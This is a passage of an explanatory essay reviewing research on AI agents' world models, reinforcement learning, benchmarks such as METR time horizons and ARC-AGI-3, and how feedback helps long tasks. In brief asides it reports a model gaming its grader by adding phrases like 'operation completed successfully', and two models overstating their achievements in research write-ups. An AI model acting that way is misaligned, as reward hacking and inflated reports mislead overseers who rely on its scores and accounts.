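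The original study's probe located the taxi more than 90% of the time even in these networks. This does not contradict the table, because a trained probe can infer the taxi's location from information that the network itself makes little use of. In a separate experiment on the shortest-path network, Beckmann and colleagues trained a probe that was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the averaged signatures. But teleporting the taxi worked less often with the probe's directions than with the signatures.

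The type of route seems to matter more than the amount of training. The noisy shortest-path network and the large random-walk network have the same design, but the shortest-path network had a far worse map even though it processed nearly twice as much text in training, about 8.4 billion items compared with 4.7 billion. However, its training routes were less varied, and it processed each one five times.

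The extra objective in the last row comes from Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. They note that a transformer has access to all earlier input, so ordinary training does little to encourage it to summarize the past in one compact description of the present state. They therefore also train the network to predict its next internal state from its current one and the next item in the list. In the taxi task, this means predicting which intersection a move leads to, and the resulting network learned the street layout best. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that another change to the training objective also improved compression and made routes more robust to detours.

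It is harder to say why the smaller networks handled detours better than the large one. They lost track of their location less often, but they had also trained on the same routes for six rounds instead of one, so their size may not explain the difference.

Beckmann and colleagues also tracked a small network during training. After 3,000 steps, it could give the exact set of legal moves at 98% of intersections but could reliably identify only 22% of the intersections themselves. By the end of training, it could identify nearly all of them. Learning just "enough of" the board may therefore sometimes be a stage that a network passes through if its training is long and varied enough.

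### A wrong map or a lost driver

A world model can be called fragmented because it is wrong, or because the agent doesn't use an accurate model reliably. In the example town, the visitor with the old map tries to turn into a lane that no longer exists. A driver with a perfect map who has lost count of the junctions may also try to turn where there is no street. Someone who sees only their turns can't tell which driver has the wrong map. Telling them where they are would help the lost driver but not the visitor, who needs a new map or time to explore.

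An AI system that fails a test of coherence may still contain most of the knowledge that the task requires, and a modest improvement in how it keeps track of its situation could make that knowledge usable. People who assume that the system lacks the knowledge could underestimate how soon it will improve. But a probe that finds an accurate map inside a system doesn't prove that the system is competent, since it can still lose track of where it is on the map.

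The taxi network fails most often when it has come a long way and still has far to go, and an agent carrying out a long, unfamiliar plan would spend much of its time in that position. But the network had to work out its location entirely from its past moves. An agent that could read a street sign every 20 moves could start a new list of moves at each sign, so it would never have to work out its location from 60 moves. The shortest-path networks would gain much less from street signs, because they have little knowledge of the streets around them even when they start from a known location.

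The evidence comes mainly from small networks that learned a single task by prediction, in worlds with fixed rules. None of these networks was trained with reinforcement learning, as today's agents are. Nobody has studied a leading language model's internal map of a whole city, let alone of a society, as thoroughly as these small networks have been studied.

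## Whether scale and reinforcement learning make world models more coherent

Today's leading agents are far larger than the taxi networks and were also trained with reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a reward. Either difference might make a patchy world model coherent.

### What imitation leaves out

Training by prediction corrects a network's errors only in situations that occur in its data, and most strongly in those that occur often. Wrong predictions about other situations do not add to the training loss.

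Suppose a network learns the five-junction town from logs of the courier's outward trips from A to E. At B, the courier always turns east. A driver at B could also go south to A, but not north, because no street runs that way. The logs contain neither move, so a perfect imitator gives both a probability of zero. Its predictions therefore don't distinguish a legal move that the courier never makes from an impossible one.

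A driver who wanders at random goes south from B half the time. After ten visits, the chance that this move is still missing from the logs is about 0.1% (0.5¹⁰). If an expert goes south by mistake once in a thousand visits, that chance is 99% after ten visits and 37% after a thousand. This helps explain why the taxi networks learned a much better map from random walks than from shortest paths. But random exploration rarely reaches situations that require a long series of correct moves, such as the second page of an electronic tax form.

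Varied data doesn't directly reward coherence either, since a network can predict each next move correctly while treating two routes to the same place as unrelated. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* argues that training a network to predict several steps ahead pushes it to represent different histories in the same way when they share a future. One test on random graphs compared a network's internal states after different routes to the same place, with the same goal. Their similarity averaged 0.29 when the network had learned to predict one step ahead and 0.44 when it had learned to predict four, on a scale where identical states would score 1.

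Training a model to predict further ahead can also create false connections. Suppose one route runs from the bank through the park to the station, and another from the school over the bridge to the station. When the researchers trained a tiny model to predict two steps ahead on a pair of routes like these, the training also strengthened the link from the bank to the bridge, a link that neither route contained. The park and the bridge both lead to the station, so learning about one changed what the model predicted about the other.

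### What a reward for success can teach

Reinforcement learning gives an agent experience of its own mistakes, which an expert's records lack. In a common method called GRPO, the agent makes several attempts at the same task. For each action a that it took after a history h, training then reduces, in simplified form,

−A log π(a | h),

where π(a | h) is the probability the agent gave to that action, and A is the reward for the whole attempt minus the average reward of the group. Actions from better-than-average attempts become more likely, and the others become less likely.

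This formula depends on what the environment did after the action only through the final reward. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* that reinforcement learning teaches agents which actions lead to reward but little about what those actions do.

A reward for success can still repair a world model if the model's errors reduce the agent's reward. If a driver has to reach every junction in the town while streets close at random, attempts that make good use of C will do better than attempts that ignore it. But if the only task is to get from A to E and no street ever closes, training will favor the usual route until the driver takes it every time. The driver then stops gathering evidence about C, so training has made its route more consistent without improving its world model. This agrees with Richens and colleagues' theorem,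 in which success requires an accurate model only if the agent's goals are varied and long enough.

The agent also learns nothing from a task on which every attempt fails, because every attempt's reward then equals the group's average and A is zero. An agent that solves a task 1% of the time has only an 8% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, compared with 57% for an agent that solves it 10% of the time. An agent may therefore need a partly accurate world model before reinforcement learning can improve it much.

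### A cube inside the network

In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with Rubik's cubes. They used the standard 3×3 cube, which has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible states, and a 2×2 version with about 3.7 million. Their transformers received the color of every square on a scrambled cube and learned to write out a shortest solution. The transformers received no updated colors after each move, so they had to keep track of the cube internally.

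Some networks learned to solve a cube puzzle only from solutions. Others first practiced predicting the color of every square after each of a series of random moves, and a third group learned solutions and colors together. Probes recovered the cube's state more accurately from the networks that had practiced predicting colors. When the researchers edited a network's activity to represent a different cube state, these networks were more likely to switch to a good move for that state. They seem to have relied more on their internal representation of the cube when choosing moves.

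The researchers then trained the networks on a second batch of scrambled cubes, either by more imitation or by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a solved cube and 0 otherwise. The table shows how many 3×3 cubes the networks solved within three moves of the minimum.

| First stage of training | After first stage | After more imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 14.7% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
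| Colors, then solutions | 23.5% | 24.2% | 27.9% |
| Colors and solutions together | 25.7% | 26.8% | 29.6% |

Reinforcement learning helped more than further imitation in every case. It added about four percentage points for the networks that had learned to predict colors and about two for the others.

Gupta and colleagues trained 41 networks for each size of cube, varying only the amount of color prediction. They then measured the correlation between how accurately probes could read the cube from each network and how much that network gained from reinforcement learning. It was 0.80 for the small cube and 0.35 for the standard one, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Without the seven networks that had the least accurate internal representations of the cube, the correlations rose to 0.94 and 0.84.

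The reason to exclude those seven is that they solved almost nothing on the small cube, so reinforcement learning had no successes to build on, and they started from a low base on the standard cube, so they had the most room to improve. But excluding them changes the standard-cube result a great deal, and the differences behind that result are small. Reinforcement learning raised every network's success rate on the standard cube by between 4 and 6.5 points. The network with no color prediction went from 12.1% to 18.5%, and the one with the most went from 38.3% to 44.4%, almost the same gain. The effect is clear on the small cube, where the network with no color prediction stayed at 0.01% and the one with the most went from 12.9% to 37.7%.

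More color prediction also meant more training overall, which could account for part of the benefit. In a separate experiment, the researchers fixed the total amount of data and divided it between colors and solutions. With the longest training, the networks did best when an eighth of the data went to colors, so extra training doesn't explain the whole benefit.

The study shows that a better world model can make reinforcement learning more effective, but not that reinforcement learning improves the world model. In the best small-cube network from the experiment with fixed data, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 15.8% to 63.8% on cubes nine moves from solved. The network may have learned to track the cube more accurately, or to choose better moves using the same internal model of the cube.

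### Rewarding correct predictions

Researchers can reward an agent for predicting the consequences of its actions, since a reward for success may teach it little about them. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), researchers at Columbia University, Microsoft Research and Dartmouth College let a language model act in an environment and recorded the results. They then gave the model the same situations and actions and rewarded it when its prediction of the result was close in meaning to the recorded one. The model received no reward for completing tasks.

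The model nevertheless became better at these tasks. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, its success rate rose from 13.0% to 32.6%. On τ²-Bench, in which an agent handles customer service requests using software tools, another model improved from 31.9% to 38.8%. When the researchers used the same data but rewarded only correct formatting, the models reached 15.1% and 32.2%, so the improvement came mainly from learning to predict. Invalid tool calls on τ²-Bench, such as calls to tools that did not exist, fell from 24.9% to 8.8% of all tool calls.

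How a model learns to predict makes a large difference. Training the ALFWorld model to reproduce the exact wording of each result lowered its success rate to 2.8%. Starting ability also mattered, since the weaker of the two models gained little on the harder customer service tasks.

Lu, Lin and colleagues combined the two kinds of learning by training agents to predict what they would observe next while they practiced tasks for a reward. The prediction training concentrated on moments when the agent had been unsure what to do and on tasks it was still failing. The table compares both approaches with training on a reward for success alone. "First" means that prediction training came before the reward for success, and "together" means that the two happened at the same time. Model size is in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

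| Task | Model size | Prediction training | Reward for success only | With prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 7 | First | 81.0% | 87.9% |
| Customer service | 8 | First | 38.0% | 43.7% |
| Household tasks | 1.5 | Together | 70.0% | 77.9% |
| Household tasks | 7 | Together | 77.6% | 80.6% |
| Online shopping | 1.5 | Together | 60.6% | 68.6% |
| Online shopping | 7 | Together | 66.5% | 70.5% |

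These results suggest that agents rewarded only for success do not learn some useful facts about their environment. The benefit was smaller for larger models, and with a better reinforcement learning method it shrank to one percentage point on the household tasks (91.8% versus 90.8%). Stronger agents may learn more about consequences from success alone, or they may have less room to improve on these tests.

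The Qwen Team (2026), which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, used prediction training on a much larger scale in *Qwen-AgentWorld*. The team collected more than ten million records of agents using search engines, command-line terminals, phones and other software. After ordinary training on such records, the models went through reinforcement learning, in which another language model compared their predictions with the real results and graded them from 1 to 5 on five qualities. These included factual accuracy and whether a prediction was consistent with itself and with earlier events.

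Over 440 steps of reinforcement learning, the smaller Qwen-AgentWorld model's consistency score rose from 2.81 to 3.10. Most of that gain came in the first 250 or so steps, whereas formatting leveled off after about 90. Factual accuracy rose from 2.03 to 2.26 but remained the lowest of the five scores. This is direct evidence that reinforcement learning can make a language model's predictions more coherent if the reward depends on coherence. But the improvement was modest, and during development a model learned to fool the grader by adding remarks such as "operation completed successfully", so the team had to change how it calculated the reward.

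Prediction training also improved a related model of the smaller size when it acted as an agent, even without practice on the tasks. Its success rate rose from 33.3% to 39.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of terminal tasks, and from 42.2% to 47.4% on the programming test SWE-Bench Pro. Its score on Claw-Eval, a set of everyday digital tasks of a kind missing from its prediction training, rose from 53.6 to 64.9. On Terminal-Bench, the predictions it wrote down before acting were correct 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9%.

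One of the terminal tasks was to repair a mail server that was rejecting messages to a mailing list. Before prediction training, the model wrongly predicted that the server would decide where to send a message before checking that the recipient existed. Because of this one error, it changed the delivery settings again and again until it ran out of time, even though the server kept rejecting the messages. After the training, it correctly predicted that the check came first, added the missing addresses and completed the task.

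A world model can be useful for training even if it is false. The Qwen Team had its larger model simulate a search engine in invented worlds, such as one with a fictional ranking of smartphones in 2029, and trained an agent to answer questions there. The agent's score on a test of real web searches rose from 34.0 to 50.3, compared with 45.6 for an agent trained with a live search engine. The simulated search engine was designed to give incomplete summaries, so the agent learned to open and read more pages. That habit is useful on the real web, even though every fact the agent read in training was false. The invented worlds still had to be consistent for the agent to combine information from several pages.

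### Scale and consistency

A larger network can store more and may have less need to give different places overlapping signatures, as the taxi network did. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on whether larger models are also more consistent. They reworded questions without changing their meaning and compared a model's result on the original wording with its most common result across the different wordings. A result could be correct, incorrect or, for factual questions, a refusal to answer. The table shows how often the two differed in Qwen 3 models of six sizes.

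| Parameters | Factual questions: correct | Factual questions: result differed | Math problems: correct | Math problems: result differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.0% | 9.1% | 62.7% | 17.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 21.8% | 83.1% | 11.4% |
| 4 billion | 1.7% | 20.3% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| 8 billion | 3.0% | 16.3% | 93.2% | 4.8% |
| 14 billion | 5.0% | 16.3% | 94.6% | 3.3% |
| 32 billion | 4.2% | 15.0% | 94.2% | 4.1% |

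Larger models were generally more consistent. Averaged over four sets of questions, models were also more consistent when they wrote out long chains of reasoning before answering. Neither change eliminated the inconsistency. Even the largest model answered about one math problem in six correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others.

The smallest model had the most consistent results on factual questions, yet it answered none of them correctly in their original wording. A model can therefore be consistent because it reliably lacks the knowledge. The models also often answered a question correctly in one wording after failing in another, so some failures came from not using knowledge they had.

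Answering reworded questions consistently is only partly comparable to having a coherent world model. A coherent system should treat two wordings of a question alike, just as it should treat two routes to the same junction alike. But these questions don't involve actions, and nothing changes between one and the next, so a model could give the same answer to every wording and still be unable to predict what would happen if it deleted a file.

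A better test would adapt Vafa and colleagues' compression test to actions like these. For example, a model could create a file either by copying another or by typing the same contents, and in each case predict the results of the same commands. No published study appears to have run such a test on the leading models of 2026.

A set of checks by the Qwen Team comes closest to testing whether world models are coherent. In some of these checks, a later result depended on something an earlier action had changed. For example, an agent might write to a file and read it many steps later. A program checked whether the model's prediction was consistent with the change. The table shows how often each model passed. The models include OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which were among the leading models of early 2026.

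| Model | Software tools | Terminal | Search | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 35 billion parameters | 54.0% | 28.0% | 48.1% | 20.6% |
| The same, after prediction training | 60.0% | 46.3% | 52.7% | 38.1% |
| Qwen 3.5, 397 billion parameters | 68.0% | 42.7% | 67.2% | 31.7% |
| The same, after prediction training | 78.0% | 51.2% | 61.8% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 53.7% | 63.4% | 61.9% |
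| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.0% | 56.1% | 80.9% | 50.8% |

Scale helped in all four areas. Prediction training helped in seven of the eight comparisons, and in terminals and programming it raised the small model's score more than an 11-fold increase in size did. But it lowered the larger model's score on search, and in similar tests with phone screens it lowered both models' scores, from 60.1% to 51.4% and from 73.8% to 64.9%. Evidently, prediction training that improves a model's understanding of one environment can weaken its understanding of another.

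Tracking changes over a long history seems much harder than predicting a single step in a simple world. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes a study in which language models trained on structured text environments such as ALFWorld predicted the next state with about 99% accuracy.

### Learning a new world on the spot

An agent carrying out a long, unfamiliar plan also has to build a model of situations that were missing from its training. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested whether language models can do this from text alone. They arranged unrelated words on a grid or a line. For grids, they listed the words in the order a random walk reached them, and for lines, they listed pairs of neighboring words. A reader could reconstruct the layout by noticing which words followed which.

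Google's Gemma 3 models and another openly available model did reconstruct the layout: their internal activity for each word came to reflect the word's position. They could also continue the walk with a legal next word. But they did much worse when the walk ended and they then had to follow an instruction to give the next word, although their activity reflected the layout just as well. They also struggled to apply rules such as "move two squares down" after seeing examples. They did much better when the researchers gave them each word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty. Lepori and colleagues call such knowledge "inert" because a model has it but cannot use it for a new task.

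GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models in 2025 that write out their reasoning, did better when the words lay on a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. When given the coordinates, the Gemini models applied the rules almost perfectly. The models could only read walks taken by someone else, and could not try moves themselves to see the results.

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of small interactive puzzles without instructions. The agent has to experiment to discover what each control does and what counts as winning, and then plan a series of moves. Its score depends on how efficiently it acts compared with people, so an agent that tries everything at random scores poorly. The foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve every puzzle and that the leading models scored below 1%.

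| Model | Date | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models at launch | March 2026 | Below 1% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | – |

Zvi Mowshowitz reported the November results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both 2026). Leading models went from almost complete failure to strong performance in eight months, so Lepori and colleagues' results are a poor guide to what models can do now.

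The setup is the software that connects a model to the puzzle and controls, for example, how the model receives the screen and what it can keep from earlier turns. GPT-6.2 Astra had the same training in both runs, so the difference of nearly 30 points must come mainly from the setup. The model scored below Claude Fable 5.2 with the standard setup and solved everything with its own. Testing it only with the standard setup would therefore have underestimated what it could do with suitable software. This matters for judging dangerous abilities, because anyone who deploys an agent can change the software without retraining the model.

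GPT-6 Astra's written descriptions of the puzzles pleased Marcus, and they show one way around the problem of inert knowledge. Once a model has written down where things are and what the controls do, it can consult the description later instead of relying on its internal activity, and it can correct the description when a move has an unexpected result.

The scores show that an agent can quickly learn enough about a small, unfamiliar world with fixed rules to reach a goal. They don't measure coherence directly, since an agent can solve a puzzle efficiently without knowing what most of the other possible moves would have done. They also can't be used to determine how much of the improvement came from scale, reinforcement learning or better use of written notes.

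## How agents fare on long tasks, and how much feedback helps them

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-3 are small worlds with fixed rules. Paid work takes longer and its rules are often unclear, but agents have improved quickly at that too, especially where a computer can check the result.

### The length of task that agents finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. It has skilled people and AI agents attempt the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each agent, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to how long the task takes a person. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long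 the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

| Model | Date of estimate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a work week |

The figures for the two Claude models come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR. The last row reflects METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the work-week figure and says the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling about every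 3.6 months.

The trend is more certain than the individual figures. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, because the suite then had too few hard tasks to tell the best models apart. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the suite's 31 tasks of more than eight hours, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* also reports that reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks of more than eight hours.

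The simple compounding formula doesn't fit METR's data well. By that formula, an agent that completes 90% of three-minute tasks should complete only 35% of 30-minute ones (0.9¹⁰). But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, length made almost no difference to how hard they were for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, longer tasks were steadily harder.

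An agent's failures also cluster on particular tasks. METR ran GPT-5 six times on each task. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would have succeeded all six times on only 1.6% of the tasks. Retrying would therefore help with some failures, but GPT-5 would probably fail again on the third of tasks where it failed every time.

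### Work that a computer cannot grade

METR's main tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check. In earlier work, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the whole result. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. A horizon of a work week on METR's tasks therefore doesn't mean that an agent can replace an employee for a week.

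The November update added some tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

But agents have improved greatly on at least one test without automatic grading. The Remote Labor Index tests them on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues reported that the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 met it on 41.3%, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

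Running a business is a different test, because an early mistake can affect months of later decisions. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had language models operate a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees. The better models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that failed badly, for instance after it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. Some models then went off on long digressions and rarely recovered. The failures had no clear connection with when the model's context window filled up, so a shortage of memory doesn't seem to explain them. Claude's return to discount codes in Anthropic's real shop was a milder lapse of the same kind. Both experiments used models released in 2024 or early 2025, so they are better evidence of how agents fail at long tasks than of how often they fail now.

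### Carrying out a plan that is already correct

An agent can fail at a long task because its plan is bad or because it makes a mistake carrying out a good one. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated execution by giving models all the knowledge and planning they needed. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to many five-letter words. At every turn, it received one word and had to add that word's number to a running total.

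All but the smallest models were nearly perfect at the first addition. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If its error rate had been constant, that would mean it got at most about 95% of turns right. Its accuracy was far higher than that at the start, but its error rate rose as the task went on.

The models did worse in later turns partly because they could see their own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues tested this by varying the share of wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. With an error-free record, the largest models were still nearly perfect at that turn, so the length of the record did not harm them. A language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, which may mean adding another mistake when the text is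 already full of them.

Access to earlier results therefore made these models less reliable. The record did not mark the wrong totals as errors, so the models had bad examples to follow and no corrections to learn from. Telling the models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem, but removing the earlier turns reduced it. Models trained to reason at length before answering were not affected, even when every earlier total was wrong.

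The researchers also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The last column shows the error rate this count would imply if mistakes were independent and equally likely at each step.

| Model | Numbers added | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

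All four models would look almost perfect on a test of ten additions, yet GPT-5 could handle 18 times as many additions as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The task is less sequential than most real plans, since a model can add the numbers in groups and in any order. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can fail at a long task even when its world model has no errors, and that better reasoning can let it complete much longer tasks without new knowledge about the world.

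### Feedback that does not measure progress

In *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (2026), Göbel, Lorang and colleagues tested how much a model gains from seeing the result of every move. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, 102 puzzles from Blocksworld, a standard planning test about rearranging stacks of blocks. In one condition, the model wrote out a whole plan and a program checked it. If the plan was invalid, the model started again without learning what was wrong. In the other, the model made one move at a time, saw where the blocks now were, and could start over whenever it liked. The model had three minutes for each puzzle. The table includes a conventional planning program for comparison and measures usage in tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes.

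| Method | Puzzles solved | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Whole plan at once | 63.7% | 44,705 |
| One move at a time, with feedback | 66.7% | 254,796 |
| Conventional planning program | 85.3% | – |

Agents solved only three more puzzles with feedback, at 5.7 times the cost. Each puzzle was run only once, so even that gain could easily be due to chance.

Göbel and colleagues contrast the feedback in Blocksworld with that in software, where a compiler error or a failed test shows that something is wrong and often where. In Blocksworld, the feedback confirmed only that a move was legal, and the model had to work out whether the move had brought it closer to the goal. It sometimes did this badly, and it abandoned six puzzles as unsolvable, including four it had solved when it wrote out whole plans.

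This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The researchers suggest a direct test, which would tell the model after each move how far it was from the goal. The whole-plan condition also gave the model valuable feedback, because the checking program's verdict let it try again when a plan failed, though the program never explained what was wrong. The median number of attempts was 2 on the puzzles the model solved and 15 on those it didn't. The study therefore compared detailed reports on each move with repeated attempts and a reliable final check, and found them about equally useful.

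The model may also have had little planning ability for feedback to improve. Its successful plans were about equally short in both conditions, and often shorter than those of a program designed to shorten plans. Göbel and colleagues suspect that the model was recalling solutions from its training data. If so, seeing the blocks after each move would not help much with a puzzle whose solution it could not recall.

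Frequent replanning can fail for a similar reason, as Vesessook and Yang showed in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (ICML 2026). Their planners used learned world models and carried out only the first part of each plan before planning again. The planners rated each plan by the state predicted at its end, even though they would replan before reaching it. When the researchers instead rated plans by the state predicted at the end of the part to be carried out, performance recovered on two standard tasks, pushing a block and crossing between two rooms.

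That correction was not enough for "deceptive" navigation, in which the agent had to use a far door. With the best way of scoring predicted outcomes, the agent succeeded in only 26.5% of trials. An agent that heads for whatever looks closest to the goal can keep running into the wall between two rooms, however often it checks its position. Steering toward intermediate waypoints raised the success rate to between 78.8% and 92.7%. The waypoints let the agent recognize progress while moving away from the goal, which its observations did not.

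### False beliefs that did little harm

An agent can also misjudge what its last action did, as in Song and Cai's example of the door that the agent wrongly believes is open. To catch such errors, Song and Cai trained a small separate model on real transitions. The language agent also predicts each action's effect, and if the two predictions disagree, the agent reconsiders before acting. The table compares agents with and without this check. A false belief here is a wrong prediction about one item's status, such as whether a subtask is complete.

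| Test | Success without check | Success with check | False beliefs without check | False beliefs with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated agents, four kinds of task | 66.8% | 83.8% | 20.5% | 7.9% |
| Real agent, workflow tasks | 75.5% | 79.5% | 17.1% | 1.4% |
| Real agent, four kinds of task, completed runs only | 100% | 100% | 17.6% | 3.5% |
| Real agent, searching a network of facts | 83.3% | 87.2% | 88.8% | 79.7% |

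The large improvement in the first row comes from a program that imitated GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. When the researchers used the real GPT-4o-mini, the check still removed most false beliefs on the first two sets of tasks, but success rose by four percentage points at most. On the workflow tasks, for example, the agent's false beliefs fell by more than 90%, but its success rate rose only from 75.5% to 79.5%.

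In the last row, the agent without the check was wrong about nearly nine-tenths of the statuses it predicted, yet it completed 83.3% of its searches. This supports the view that an agent can succeed with a poor world model if it sees the true state often enough. In these tests, the environment returned the actual state after every action, so the agent could correct a false belief before it did much damage. An agent that had to rely on its own predictions for many steps would probably have done much worse.

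### Errors that give no signal

Feedback cannot correct a mistake that it does not reveal. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested this by asking six language models to write plans for 100 cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen with 77 possible actions and 262 objects. Some errors blocked the next action, such as trying to chop a lettuce that was still in the fridge. Others had no visible effect at the time. If a robot cuts raw chicken and then uses the same board for salad, every action succeeds, but the salad is contaminated and the robot cannot make it safe later.

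Between 29% and 56% of each model's plans contained at least one hidden failure. GPT-5.4, one of the leading models of early 2026, had the highest rate. No model produced error-free plans for more than 17% of the tasks. The researchers then tried several ways to improve GPT-5.4's plans.

| Method | Blocked actions per plan | Hidden failures per plan | Error-free plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan at once | 1.75 | 1.11 | 13% |
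| One action at a time, with feedback | 0.06 | 1.98 | 10% |
| Whole plan, with effects predicted before each action | 0.47 | 0.34 | 54% |

Feedback almost eliminated the blocked actions, but hidden failures rose by nearly 80%. Lu and colleagues attribute the rise to the extra actions the model took while correcting visible errors, since each one could contaminate something. Counting only blocked actions would therefore overstate how much feedback helped.

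Prediction worked much better. In the last row of the table, the model had to predict how each action would change the kitchen, look for problems and revise the action if it found any, all without receiving information from the kitchen while it planned. Asking it only to track the kitchen's state left hidden failures at 1.13 per plan, while asking it only to check for hazards reduced them to 0.55. GPT-5.4 evidently had a good deal of knowledge about contamination already but often failed to use it unless the instructions prompted it to.

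The error rates depend on the rules that the researchers chose. Some are strict, such as the requirement to wash dirty eggshells before cracking them, which many cooks ignore. But contamination is a real danger, and neither agents nor human cooks can see bacteria. Human cooks keep raw chicken away from salad because they have learned that it can contaminate other food. An agent needs an accurate belief about this effect too, because more observations won't reveal the contamination.

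### Plentiful experiments and missing ideas

Machine learning research seems well suited to learning from feedback, because an experiment produces a measurable result and a failed one usually wastes only time and money. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that it had asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

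Objective feedback was therefore not enough. An experiment can show whether a change helped, but the agent still has to think of the right change and interpret the result correctly. Both models overstated their achievements in their write-ups. A single research problem can't show how widely this limit applies, and the newer models' results don't show whether they are better at inventing methods, because they already knew the answer.

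### Which feedback has helped

Feedback helps most clearly when it reveals a specific problem that the agent already knows how to fix. In SIMMER, a blocked action usually meant that the model had skipped an obvious step, such as picking up the knife, and could add it. The robots in *VLCP* completed about ten times as many tasks when the model looked again at the scene every 50 steps. In the tests with the real GPT-4o-mini, regular reports of the true state seem to have kept false beliefs from doing much harm.

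Software provides such feedback throughout a task, which probably helps explain why METR's time horizons have grown so quickly. But the same automatic checks make it easier to train models by reinforcement learning, as Newsroom America notes. An agent's success at programming could come from responding to errors it sees during the task or from skills it acquired in training, and we can't tell from the time horizons alone how much each contributes.

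The distinction matters for work in which agents can't find out promptly that they have made an error. If agents depend mainly on feedback during the task, their progress in software should carry over poorly to such work. But scores on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, which suggests that a good deal does carry over, since agents have no automatic test of whether their work matches a professional's.

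## How people and organizations succeed with inaccurate models

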